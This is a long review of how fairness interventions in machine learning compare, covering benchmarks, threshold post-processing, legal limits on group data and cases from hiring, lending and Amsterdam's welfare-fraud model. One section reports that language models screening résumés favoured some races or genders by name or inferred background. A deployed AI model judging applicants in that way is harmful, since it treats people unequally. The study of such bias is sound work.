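*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested four fairness methods and several ordinary models on five datasets. The fairness methods were feature repair, a fairness penalty, a limit on the covariance between group membership and the decision boundary, and two simple models, one per group, adjusted until selection rates are similar. The researchers repeated each run on ten random splits of the data, with two thirds for training and one third for testing.

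No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and the results of a single method varied a lot from one train-test split to another. On census income data, for example, the covariance method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness to women, but its ratio of selection rates changed so much between splits that the researchers thought it might be a less desirable choice. Some instability is expected with small datasets, and the smallest, from the New Haven firefighters' exam, has 118 people and leaves about 39 for testing. But small samples can't be the whole explanation, because the census data have about 30,000 records.

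Data preparation also affected the results. When the researchers coded race as two categories instead of several, feature repair followed by one common type of classifier became consistently more accurate. Published results for two methods may therefore differ only because their inventors prepared the data differently.

Many fairness measures were correlated in these tests. Methods that did well on one comparison of error rates tended to do well on others, and the difference between groups' selection rates was closely related to their ratio. Friedler and colleagues therefore recommend reporting error rates by group plus one measure of selection rates, instead of inventing new measures.

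In their survey, Pessach and Shmueli write that post-processing methods "typically obtain inferior results" because they are applied so late. The early benchmark can't support this claim, because it included no post-processing method. They instead cite a theoretical paper whose evidence is a set of constructed examples.

### When correcting a finished model fails

In the main example of *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), post-processing for equalized odds does no better than a coin toss.

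Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 900 in group 1 but only 100 in group 2 would be good workers. In both groups, 80% of the good workers and 20% of the others pass a skills test.

| | People | Good workers | Share who are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, passed | 740 | 720 | 97% |
| Group 1, failed | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| Group 2, passed | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| Group 2, failed | 740 | 20 | 3% |

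The most accurate model selects everyone whose chance is above 50%, which means all of group 1 and none of group 2, and makes 200 errors. A post-processing method that uses only these decisions and each person's group can't distinguish between members of the same group. To equalize the error rates, it has to accept the same share of both groups at random, which makes about 1,000 of the 2,000 decisions wrong. Selecting everyone who passed the test would also satisfy equalized odds, with only 400 errors.

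The problem disappears if the employer keeps the scores. With a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, it selects exactly the people who passed. This works because the scores still contain the test result, which was lost in the yes-or-no decisions. It agrees with the theorem by Hardt and colleagues that a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal rule after post-processing.

Woodworth and colleagues also give an example in which scores don't help. If the model can use only one feature, it will use group membership, which predicts performance slightly better than the test does, so its scores will depend only on group membership. An employer who insists on a very simple model could run into a milder version of this problem.

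The paper concludes that developers have to consider fairness during training. But its procedure trains a model with a fairness constraint and then corrects the result on separate data, which is a post-processing step.

### Comparing models at the same gap

Cruz and Hardt tested whether post-processing does worse than other methods on real data. They identified two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually made post-processing remove the gap between groups completely, while other methods left some of it and kept more accuracy. The methods also started from different models, so another method could look better because its underlying scores were better.

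The relaxed linear program described earlier solves the problem of unequal gaps. The proposed remedy for the unequal models is "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness.

Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and model B is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 points, so neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 79%, then A has the better scores. Adjusting A's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points should then leave it at least as accurate as the original B, at 78%.

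The experiment checked this prediction on a large scale. It used four ordinary types of model and five fairness methods:

- two pre-processing methods, learned fair representations and a tool that removes correlations between the features and the group
- three in-processing methods, which were the exponentiated gradient and grid search versions of the reductions method, and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting (a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence)

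Combining these gave 20 algorithms. Cruz and Hardt ran 11 tests on six datasets, and in each test they trained every algorithm 50 times with different settings, for a total of 11,000 models. Five of the datasets come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and have between 600,000 and 2.3 million records each. The sixth is a medical survey with about 49,000 records.

In each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate. They then adjusted its thresholds to meet each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data. At every gap, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any original model with the same or a smaller gap, whichever method had produced it, within the 95% confidence intervals.

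The choice of that model had little to do with fairness. On two of the five main census tasks, it was an ordinary gradient boosting model. On the other three, it came from a fairness method whose effect on fairness the researchers had then reversed. This may be partly because some fairness methods require much more computation. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting, while solving the linear program usually took a few seconds.

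Some of the 11 tests were more demanding than others. Five compared only Black and white people, and in four of those the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points. In two of those four, the gap was below 1 point, so there was almost nothing to correct. The tests with four racial groups are better evidence, since the gap on the income task was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

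### Where the result applies

The method that performed best requires each new person's group membership at decision time, so US employers can't legally use it on employment tests if the groups are defined by race or sex.

The experiment also treated the recorded labels as true when measuring both accuracy and gaps. It covered only equalized odds, so it provides no evidence about predictive parity. A theorem by Lipton and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for equal selection rates. Cruz and Hardt say their work doesn't show whether anyone should equalize error rates.

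All the data were tables of features such as age and education, not images or text. This probably explains why the failures that Woodworth and colleagues described did not appear. Gradient boosting works very well on tables, so its scores are probably close to the best possible, and the post-processing method used those scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The models could also use as many features as they needed.

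The confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores learned from smaller datasets may be further from the best possible. An employer with 2,000 ratings has far fewer records than even that survey, so it should probably test both approaches on its own data instead of assuming that thresholds will work better.

### How the ranking changes with the question

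The benchmark by Defrance and colleagues compares ten methods: four pre-processing, five in-processing and one post-processing, which is the software that Cruz and Hardt released. Defrance and colleagues varied the fairness definition, the way they defined groups, and whether the system should output scores or decisions.

The type of output, a score or a yes-or-no decision, made the largest difference to the post-processing method. In one task, predicting who has public health insurance, an ordinary model reached an AUC of 81.2% (AUC measures how well scores rank people). Post-processing for demographic parity lowered this to about 68% to 70%, while an in-processing penalty designed for scores kept it at 81.2%. Post-processing returns only a yes or a no, so it can't rank two people who both get a yes. That would be a serious drawback for a recruiter who wanted a ranking.

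For decisions, the order reversed. In the following results, the limit is the largest gap allowed between any group's selection rate and the overall rate, as a share of the overall rate. The groups are defined separately by sex, by age and by race. An ordinary model is 78.8% accurate.

| Limit | Group thresholds: accuracy | Exponentiated gradient: accuracy | The other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
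| 10% | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met the limit |
| 30% | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met the limit |
| 50% | 78.9% | 72.3% | Seven met it, with 78.6% to 78.9% accuracy |

An employer satisfied with the loosest limit could choose almost any method, but only group thresholds met the strict ones without a large loss. Pre-processing methods generally had trouble reaching small gaps. Gaps were also larger across groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women, than across groups defined by race or sex alone. A method that looks adequate for two broad groups may therefore fail for smaller ones.

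Defrance and colleagues also used the student dataset that contains both people's biased predictions and the actual exam results. They trained every method on the predictions and measured its accuracy against both sets of labels. Fairer models were less accurate against the predictions but more accurate against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels had worse trade-offs on the exam results.

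One would expect this reversal if some methods score well by reproducing people's prejudices. The result comes from only 856 students, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain, but it is a serious problem for any ranking based on a single set of questionable labels. Supervisors' ratings are probably more open to this bias than census answers about income or employment, so the problem is greater for the employer than for Cruz and Hardt's data.

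### When adjusting thresholds makes the gap larger

Group thresholds can also fail in ordinary use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied the threshold tool from the Fairlearn library to eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Each evaluation used two or three types of model, giving 21 cases in total.

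When the tool aimed for demographic parity, the gap in selection rates shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points. It grew in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. Of the three cases between 5 and 20 points, it shrank in two and grew in one.

Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement problems. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates, however small the groups are. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one person has a selection rate of 0% or 100%, so that person alone can determine the gap. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 cases.

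The remaining failure involved a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on data about 395 students. The tool had chosen its thresholds on the same records used to train the model. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores for them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. Choosing the thresholds on held-out records shrank the gap in this case too.

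| Case | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, all groups | 54.5 points | 71.4 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, groups of at least 30 | 38.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Students, random forest, thresholds from training records | 23.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Students, random forest, thresholds from held-out records | 23.5 points | 0.7 points |
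| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

With so few students, a final gap of 0.7 points may be partly due to chance. Both checks are still consistent with the larger experiment, because Cruz and Hardt used only the largest racial groups and chose their thresholds on separate data.

The evidence that thresholds harm models with small gaps is weaker. Two of the three failures come from the agricultural loans, where the groups are types of business rather than people. In the third, the gap grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points.

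The agricultural result may not be due to the fairness constraint. The original model used an ordinary threshold and predicted default for about 2% of each type of business, so any gap between the types had to be small. The tool instead maximized balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the error rates for people who default and people who don't. Predicted defaults rose to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of the loans defaulted. Narla acknowledges that the study changed the objective and added the constraint at the same time, without testing the new objective alone.

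In consumer lending, one model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment, the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in each of the four groups, twice the actual rate. The lender would have achieved parity by turning away many people who would have repaid.

The count of 14 also includes the same law school data twice, processed in different ways. Counting it once and excluding tiny groups gives 10 successes out of 11 or 11 out of 12, depending on which version is kept. The basic finding still holds, but it rests on fewer independent datasets than evaluations.

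### Why different methods approach the same rule

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) helps to explain why thresholds do so well. It proves that every Pareto-optimal decision rule applies a threshold to the true chance of success in each group. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule could improve fairness without losing performance, or improve performance without losing fairness. The result holds whether the developer uses pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing.

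The theorem covers exact equality, partial fairness, and goals such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible. But it allows only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds, the definition that Cruz and Hardt tested.

The thresholds can also select the people least likely to benefit. Suppose a medical treatment helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't, and the clinic wants the average benefit to be equal in two groups. In a simulation with such benefits, when the gap between the averages had to be small, the best rules selected the people in the better-off group who were least likely to have the disease. They narrowed the gap partly by withholding treatment from the people in that group who were most likely to need it. A developer who checked only the gap in average benefit would not notice this.

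Wilms and Heitz then used census income data to examine an in-processing method that makes decisions without access to the sensitive attribute. When it reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 points, it behaved as if it had a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other, although the thresholds were not sharp. The other features apparently carried enough information about group membership to make this possible.

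Explicit group thresholds were more accurate than this method at both points the researchers examined. They argue that access to group membership doesn't explain the difference, because the method also did worse where fairness played no role and both groups should have had the same threshold. That shows the method has other weaknesses, but knowing the group may still have helped at the 5-point gap. The researchers also picked the best thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours their approach.

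### Employers that lack labels or group data

An employer that doesn't know applicants' groups at decision time can't use the method that performs best in most of these comparisons. The ranking of the other methods gives some guidance. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had better trade-offs than the two pre-processing methods. But the tests did not compare versions that receive the group as an input with versions that don't, so the ranking could be different for group-blind models. The benchmark by Hsu and colleagues did separate methods by access to group data, but for predictive parity.

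If its old records include group membership, the employer can still use group thresholds as a benchmark. It can fit them on those records and compare their accuracy with that of the best group-blind model, both at a 5-point gap. The difference estimates how much accuracy the employer loses by not knowing applicants' groups. An employer with no group data can't make this comparison. It also can't check whether the rankings hold for its own applicants, because all of these experiments used group membership to measure the gap.

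Untrustworthy labels also undermine the rankings, because the model that scores as most accurate may just be the one that best reproduces harsh supervisors' ratings. The employer would probably learn more about which method to choose from careful second ratings of a few hundred people than from a benchmark of thousands of models.

We can learn even less from these experiments about missing outcomes. Most of the datasets record an outcome for everyone, and the lending data cover only approved loans. None of the comparisons tested how the methods perform on applicants who had been rejected earlier. An employer that fits group thresholds to past hires could therefore widen the gap among its applicants even while following the best-supported advice in this literature.

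## How do the three conditions together narrow the choice in a real case?

An employer often has doubtful ratings, no outcomes for the people it rejected and legal limits on group data at the same time. The table shows which mechanisms are left for each combination of conditions and what they don't guarantee. Labels are "missing" when only the people selected by an earlier decision have outcomes. "Training methods" are penalties, constraints, adversarial training and the reductions method. "Blind corrections" adjust a finished model using only people's features.

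| Labels | Group membership known | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity or equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | At decision time | Group thresholds, feature repair; accuracy may fall | Group thresholds, randomized if necessary; accuracy may fall | Separate calibration with group thresholds; unreliable for small groups |
| Trusted | In training only | Training methods, blind corrections; a gap may remain, and proxies affect who benefits | Training methods, blind corrections; a gap may remain | Group-robust training or calibration; a gap may remain |
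| Trusted | Never | None | None | None; ordinary training may come close, but nobody can check |
| Biased | At decision time | Group thresholds; the ranking within each group may be wrong | Equal opportunity: group thresholds, if good workers were underrated regardless of their features. Equalized odds: only after correcting the labels | Separate calibration, only after correcting the labels |
| Biased | In training only | Training methods, blind corrections; a gap may remain, and the ranking may be wrong | Training methods, on the same conditions; a gap may remain | Group-robust training, only after correcting the labels |
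| Biased | Never | None | None | None |
| Missing | At decision time | Group thresholds; the ranking is doubtful for people unlike those selected before | None from the records alone; group thresholds if the records explain past selection, or after accepting some people at random | Separate calibration with group thresholds; no guarantee for people unlike those selected before |
| Missing | In training only | Training methods, blind corrections; a gap may remain | None from the records alone; training methods on the same conditions | Group-robust training; no guarantee for people unlike those selected before |
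| Missing | Never | None | None | None |

"None" means that no mechanism can reliably satisfy the fairness definition while still choosing people by their features. A lottery would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds in every row, without labels or group data, but it wouldn't help an employer find good workers.

The nine combinations with no usable mechanism all arise because nobody ever recorded group membership. Wrong or missing labels rarely rule out a mechanism completely, but they add assumptions, and the mechanism can fail if those are false. If the data contain no outcomes, only the options in the demographic parity column remain.

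### How one condition changes the others

Suppose an employer trusts its ratings, knows each applicant's group and wants equalized odds. The simplest solution is to set a separate threshold for each group. If the law forbids that, the employer has to use a training method or a correction that doesn't look at group membership, and some of the gap in error rates may remain.

Suppose the employer also discovers that supervisors underrated group 2. Equalized odds no longer makes sense on those ratings. The employer can switch to equal opportunity, if the supervisors' mistakes were unrelated to people's features, or to demographic parity, whose fairness step needs no labels.

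But demographic parity isn't automatically right when the labels are wrong. If half of group 2's 1,000 people can do the job well, as in the earlier example, then to match group 1's selection rate of 56% the employer would have to select at least 60 people from group 2 who can't. The employer needs to know roughly how biased the ratings are to judge whether equal selection rates are a reasonable goal.

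The ban on group thresholds also makes demographic parity harder to defend, because a rule that doesn't use group membership may have to rely on features unrelated to the job to achieve it. Many US employers distrust their labels, which is a reason to choose demographic parity, but they also can't use group membership, which is a reason to avoid it.

### Hiring on supervisors' ratings

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) contrasts two invented cases. A developer whose model works badly for women with heart attacks adds more records of women, and the model improves. A co-worker does the same for a model that predicts who would be a suitable lab technician, but that model still rates women as less suitable. The labels in the second case are human ratings, so the extra records only repeat the raters' judgements.

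An employer in his position has labels that are both biased and missing, because supervisors rate only the people it hired. In the earlier example, a model that accepted only people with high scores seemed to select 80% of group 2's good workers (200 of the 250 whom recruiters had hired) but actually selected 40%. Suppose supervisors also gave bad ratings to a fifth of the 250, regardless of their features. The records would then contain 200 well-rated people, 160 of them with high scores, so the measured rate would still be 80%. This kind of rating error doesn't distort the rate that equal opportunity compares across groups, but the error caused by selection is as large as before.

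In the US, the employer can't use race or sex when it scores an applicant, so the "in training only" rows apply even if every applicant gives both on the application form. The employer could use a training method to pursue equal opportunity only if the supervisors' mistakes were unrelated to features and the information in the files explains past hiring decisions. The files are unlikely to explain those decisions if recruiters also interviewed applicants.

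Getting a better label seems the best first step. Second ratings would cover only people the employer hired, but a work-sample test could fix both the labels and the coverage because the employer can also give it to applicants it would normally reject. The employer can then train several models on the results and, among those that are about equally accurate, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. It may need a fairness constraint only if that gap is still too large.

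### Mortgages with outcomes only for approved loans

A mortgage lender has a better label, because a borrower either makes the payments or doesn't. But the lender learns this years later, and only for the loans it approved. US mortgage lenders usually know applicants' race and sex but can't use either to decide on a loan, so this case belongs in the row where labels are missing and group data is available only in training.

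The lender can check predictive parity by comparing the two groups' repayment rates among approved loans of the same age. But equal rates don't prove that it held both groups to the same standard, because a group with many very safe borrowers can have a high average repayment rate even if the lender also approved riskier people from that group.

Equal opportunity depends on the cutoff as well as the model. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, derive the most profitable rule for a bank, which is to lend when the chance of repayment p satisfies

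p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Here α is the profit if the borrower repays, β is the loss if the borrower defaults, and γ is what the bank would earn by using the money elsewhere. With α = $25,000, β = $100,000 and γ = $5,000, the cutoff is 84%. If competition reduces the profit to $15,000, the cutoff rises to 91%.

Raising the cutoff can create a gap between groups without any change in the model. Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay. In group 1, 60 of them score 95%, 30 score 88% and 10 score below 80%. In group 2, the numbers are 40, 50 and 10. At a cutoff of 84%, the bank approves 90 of these applicants in each group. At 91%, it approves 60 in group 1 and 40 in group 2.

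The bank could close this gap by keeping the lower cutoff for everyone, which doesn't use race in any individual decision. A loan to someone with an 88% chance of repaying earns an average of 0.88 × $15,000 − 0.12 × $100,000 = $1,200, which is $3,800 less than the bank would earn by using the money elsewhere.

In reality, the bank wouldn't know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Weighting the approved loans is more plausible here than in hiring, because a lender that follows written rules has a record of almost everything that affected its decisions. But weighting can't help with applicants below a cutoff if the lender never approved anyone below it.

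The lender could approve a small random sample of people just below the cutoff, who are the least likely of those it rejects to lose their homes. The sample would show how many more reliable borrowers in each group a slightly lower cutoff would reach, which is probably enough to decide whether to lower it. It wouldn't show the overall true positive rate, because that also depends on people far below the cutoff.

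### Résumé screening by a language model

Some employers now give a job advertisement and a résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask it whether to interview the applicant. Nobody trained the model on the employer's own hires, so there may be no outcome to compare its answers with. If there is none, the employer cannot check or enforce equal opportunity or predictive parity.

It can still test whether the model reacts to a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs for real job postings, answering only yes or no.

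GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned a yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. The 13 models released in 2024 or later had either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. Most of the later models also favoured women. An employer therefore can't assume that a gap found in one model will exist in its successor or favour the same group.

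The average gap also doesn't show how often the answer changed. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant who loses an interview because of their name isn't helped when another applicant gains one. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, since the model might also react differently to two typically white names.

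A paired test like this needs neither outcomes nor real applicants' group membership, because the researchers assign the names. It is closer to counterfactual fairness than to any definition in the table. However, it measures only the effect of the name, and the result can depend on the instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Prompts telling the models to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but did not prevent this.

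Language models can infer group membership from a résumé even when the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés without names, adding details typical of four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. The models inferred both ethnicity and gender well. A candidate's languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped reveal gender. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and white men, and asking them to explain their decisions may have made the bias worse.

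Removing the list of languages wouldn't be enough either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept the languages identical across 620 résumés, and nine models still recovered applicants' background from the remaining text at a rate of 0.757. In German, a job title often reveals gender, as in "Ingenieur" and "Ingenieurin". *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) notes that most earlier research used English, where grammatical gender matters less.

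These models can therefore behave like group-aware rules even when the employer has no group data. The employer can't easily correct them, because a one-word answer doesn't include a score to which a threshold could be applied. The employer could ask for a rating from 0 to 100, but a rating of 70 wouldn't necessarily mean a 70% probability.

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) offers a partial solution for models that reveal the probabilities of their possible answers. The developer asks the model questions suited to the fairness definition and uses the probabilities as features for a small, separate classifier, which a fairness mechanism can then adjust. For demographic parity, the questions could cover the applicant's suitability and likely group, which the best blind rule combines. The method worked well on five datasets, but training the classifier requires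 labelled examples. An employer without outcome data would have to use another label, such as recruiters' past decisions, and might reproduce the bias in those decisions.

Karvonen and Marks instead change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a résumé. They find directions in the activations that correspond to race and gender, then move every applicant to the same position along those directions. This reduced bias in all the scenarios they tested, without using an applicant's recorded group at decision time. The method doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because the groups may still differ in experience or education, and it requires access to the model's internals.

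For most employers, the practical option is to run paired tests with their own job postings and instructions, compare selection rates among applicants who volunteer their group membership, and repeat both whenever the model or prompt changes. They should also interview some applicants the model rejected and follow up the people they interview, so that they eventually have data on outcomes.

### Who controls the model and who controls the decision

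An employer that uses a commercial language model can't retrain it, and often can't retrain conventional screening software either. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish the "prediction-modeler", who builds the model, from the "decision-maker", who uses it. They argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. The mortgage example supports this, since the gap there came entirely from a new cutoff.

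The decision-maker has to tell the modeler which outcome to predict and which groups to compare. In return, it needs more than a finished model:

- probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, because the modeler doesn't know what each kind of mistake costs
- the model's overall accuracy
- a calibration function for each group, which converts scores into actual chances
- the distribution of those chances within each group, which shows how many people a given threshold would select

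With this information, a buyer can calculate thresholds for most of the common definitions. Training methods require closer cooperation because the modeler needs to know the fairness definition, and often the decision rule, in advance. If the buyer later changes the threshold, the model may no longer satisfy the definition.

Scantamburlo and colleagues expect independent buyers to rely on post-processing. In US hiring, this conflicts with the law, which bars buyers from setting different thresholds by race or sex. A buyer can still move the single threshold, add a blind correction or choose another product. A blind correction requires the applicants' features and some past records with group membership, so the contract should give the buyer access to both.

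Sellers may also be liable. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling gives sellers a reason to provide results for each group before a customer asks, though it didn't decide whether the claims are true.

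### What published guides cover

The best-known guide to choosing a fairness definition is probably the fairness tree from Aequitas, an open-source audit tool. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) reproduces it. Users first choose between fair representation and fair errors. Those who choose representation arrive at demographic parity or equal numbers from each group without reaching the question about labels, which is sensible because neither definition needs labels.

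Users who choose a fairness definition based on errors must then decide whether they trust the labels. If they do, the tree leads to a specific error rate, which depends on whether the decision helps or punishes people. If they don't, it leads to counterfactual fairness, which is difficult for an employer to use because it requires a causal model that experts may dispute. The handbook also says that the labels in most datasets are trustworthy, which seems too optimistic for labels based on performance ratings or past investigations.

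The Fairness Compass, the decision tree in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, covers labels more thoroughly. It distinguishes objective measurements, such as a biopsy, from human judgements, and recommends trying to correct biased labels. If the labels can't be corrected, it leads to demographic parity and related definitions. An employer that distrusts its ratings would therefore get different answers from the two trees.

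The order of the questions in the Compass is also a problem, because users must decide whether the groups' base rates really differ before they consider whether the labels are reliable. An employer whose only evidence about base rates comes from supervisors can't decide whether the rates differ without first judging whether the labels are reliable.

The answers also depend heavily on values. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) applies the Compass to a bank that wants to improve representation and arrives at demographic parity. But the Compass's creators suggest that a lender might focus on approving creditworthy people equally often across groups, which leads to equal opportunity. A bank can use a decision tree to record why it chose one definition, but not to show that the choice was right.

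In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng advises users who can't answer a question to try both branches and pick the definition they prefer. This may help with a question about values, but it doesn't help determine whether the labels are accurate, which the employer needs to investigate.

Neither tree includes a question about whether the system may know a person's group at decision time, so an employer could follow either one to equalized odds and only then learn that it can't legally use the usual mechanism. The framework by Hsu and colleagues compares mechanisms by how much group data they need and how much engineering work they take, but it leaves the choice of definition to the user and doesn't cover biased labels. Pessach and Shmueli name all three conditions but don't turn them into a procedure.

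Toolkits mostly help with measurement. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) recommend in *Aequitas* that policymakers audit a system before accepting it and regularly afterwards. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* tells users to consider whether demographic parity measures fairness in their situation. This is good advice, but it doesn't help an employer determine which mechanism it can use.

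An employer could settle most of the choice by using the Compass to choose a fairness definition and the framework by Hsu and colleagues to choose a mechanism. It should first establish how the labels came about, when it may use group membership, and which parts of the system it can change.

### When no mechanism fits

An employer can sometimes change the conditions instead of the mechanism. Choosing a better label can replace biased or missing outcomes with usable ones. It may also reduce a gap between groups when nobody knows people's groups, although the employer couldn't confirm this. Asking volunteers to state their group, or having a trusted third party collect the data, can let the employer use mechanisms that need group membership only in training.

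Changing the definition is quicker but easier to abuse. An employer that can't measure true positive rates can reasonably report selection rates and paired tests instead, but it shouldn't claim that these results show equal opportunity, or choose a definition because its current model already satisfies it.

The remaining option is to leave the decision to people. Amsterdam eventually chose this over Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city took its labels from past investigations and admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. None of the model's 15 features was itself a protected characteristic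 such as gender or ethnicity.

The choice of definition determined whom the original model seemed to treat unfairly.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

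The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last, a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data were labeled "investigation worthy", so the measures were bound to conflict. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

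It then reweighted the training data by whether applicants had a Western nationality. On recent applications, which investigators checked without consequences for the applicants, the gap between these groups almost disappeared. But the correction increased the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants.

In a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the increase to a threshold that was too low but can't fully explain the reversal. Reweighting doesn't guarantee equal shares of wrongful flags even with trustworthy labels, and the city's labels were subjective and came from an unrepresentative set of past investigations.

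The city shelved the model that November. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for Smart Check, lists it as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot finding that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Without the model, caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, and the city's analysis had found that women were more likely than men to be wrongly investigated under this process.
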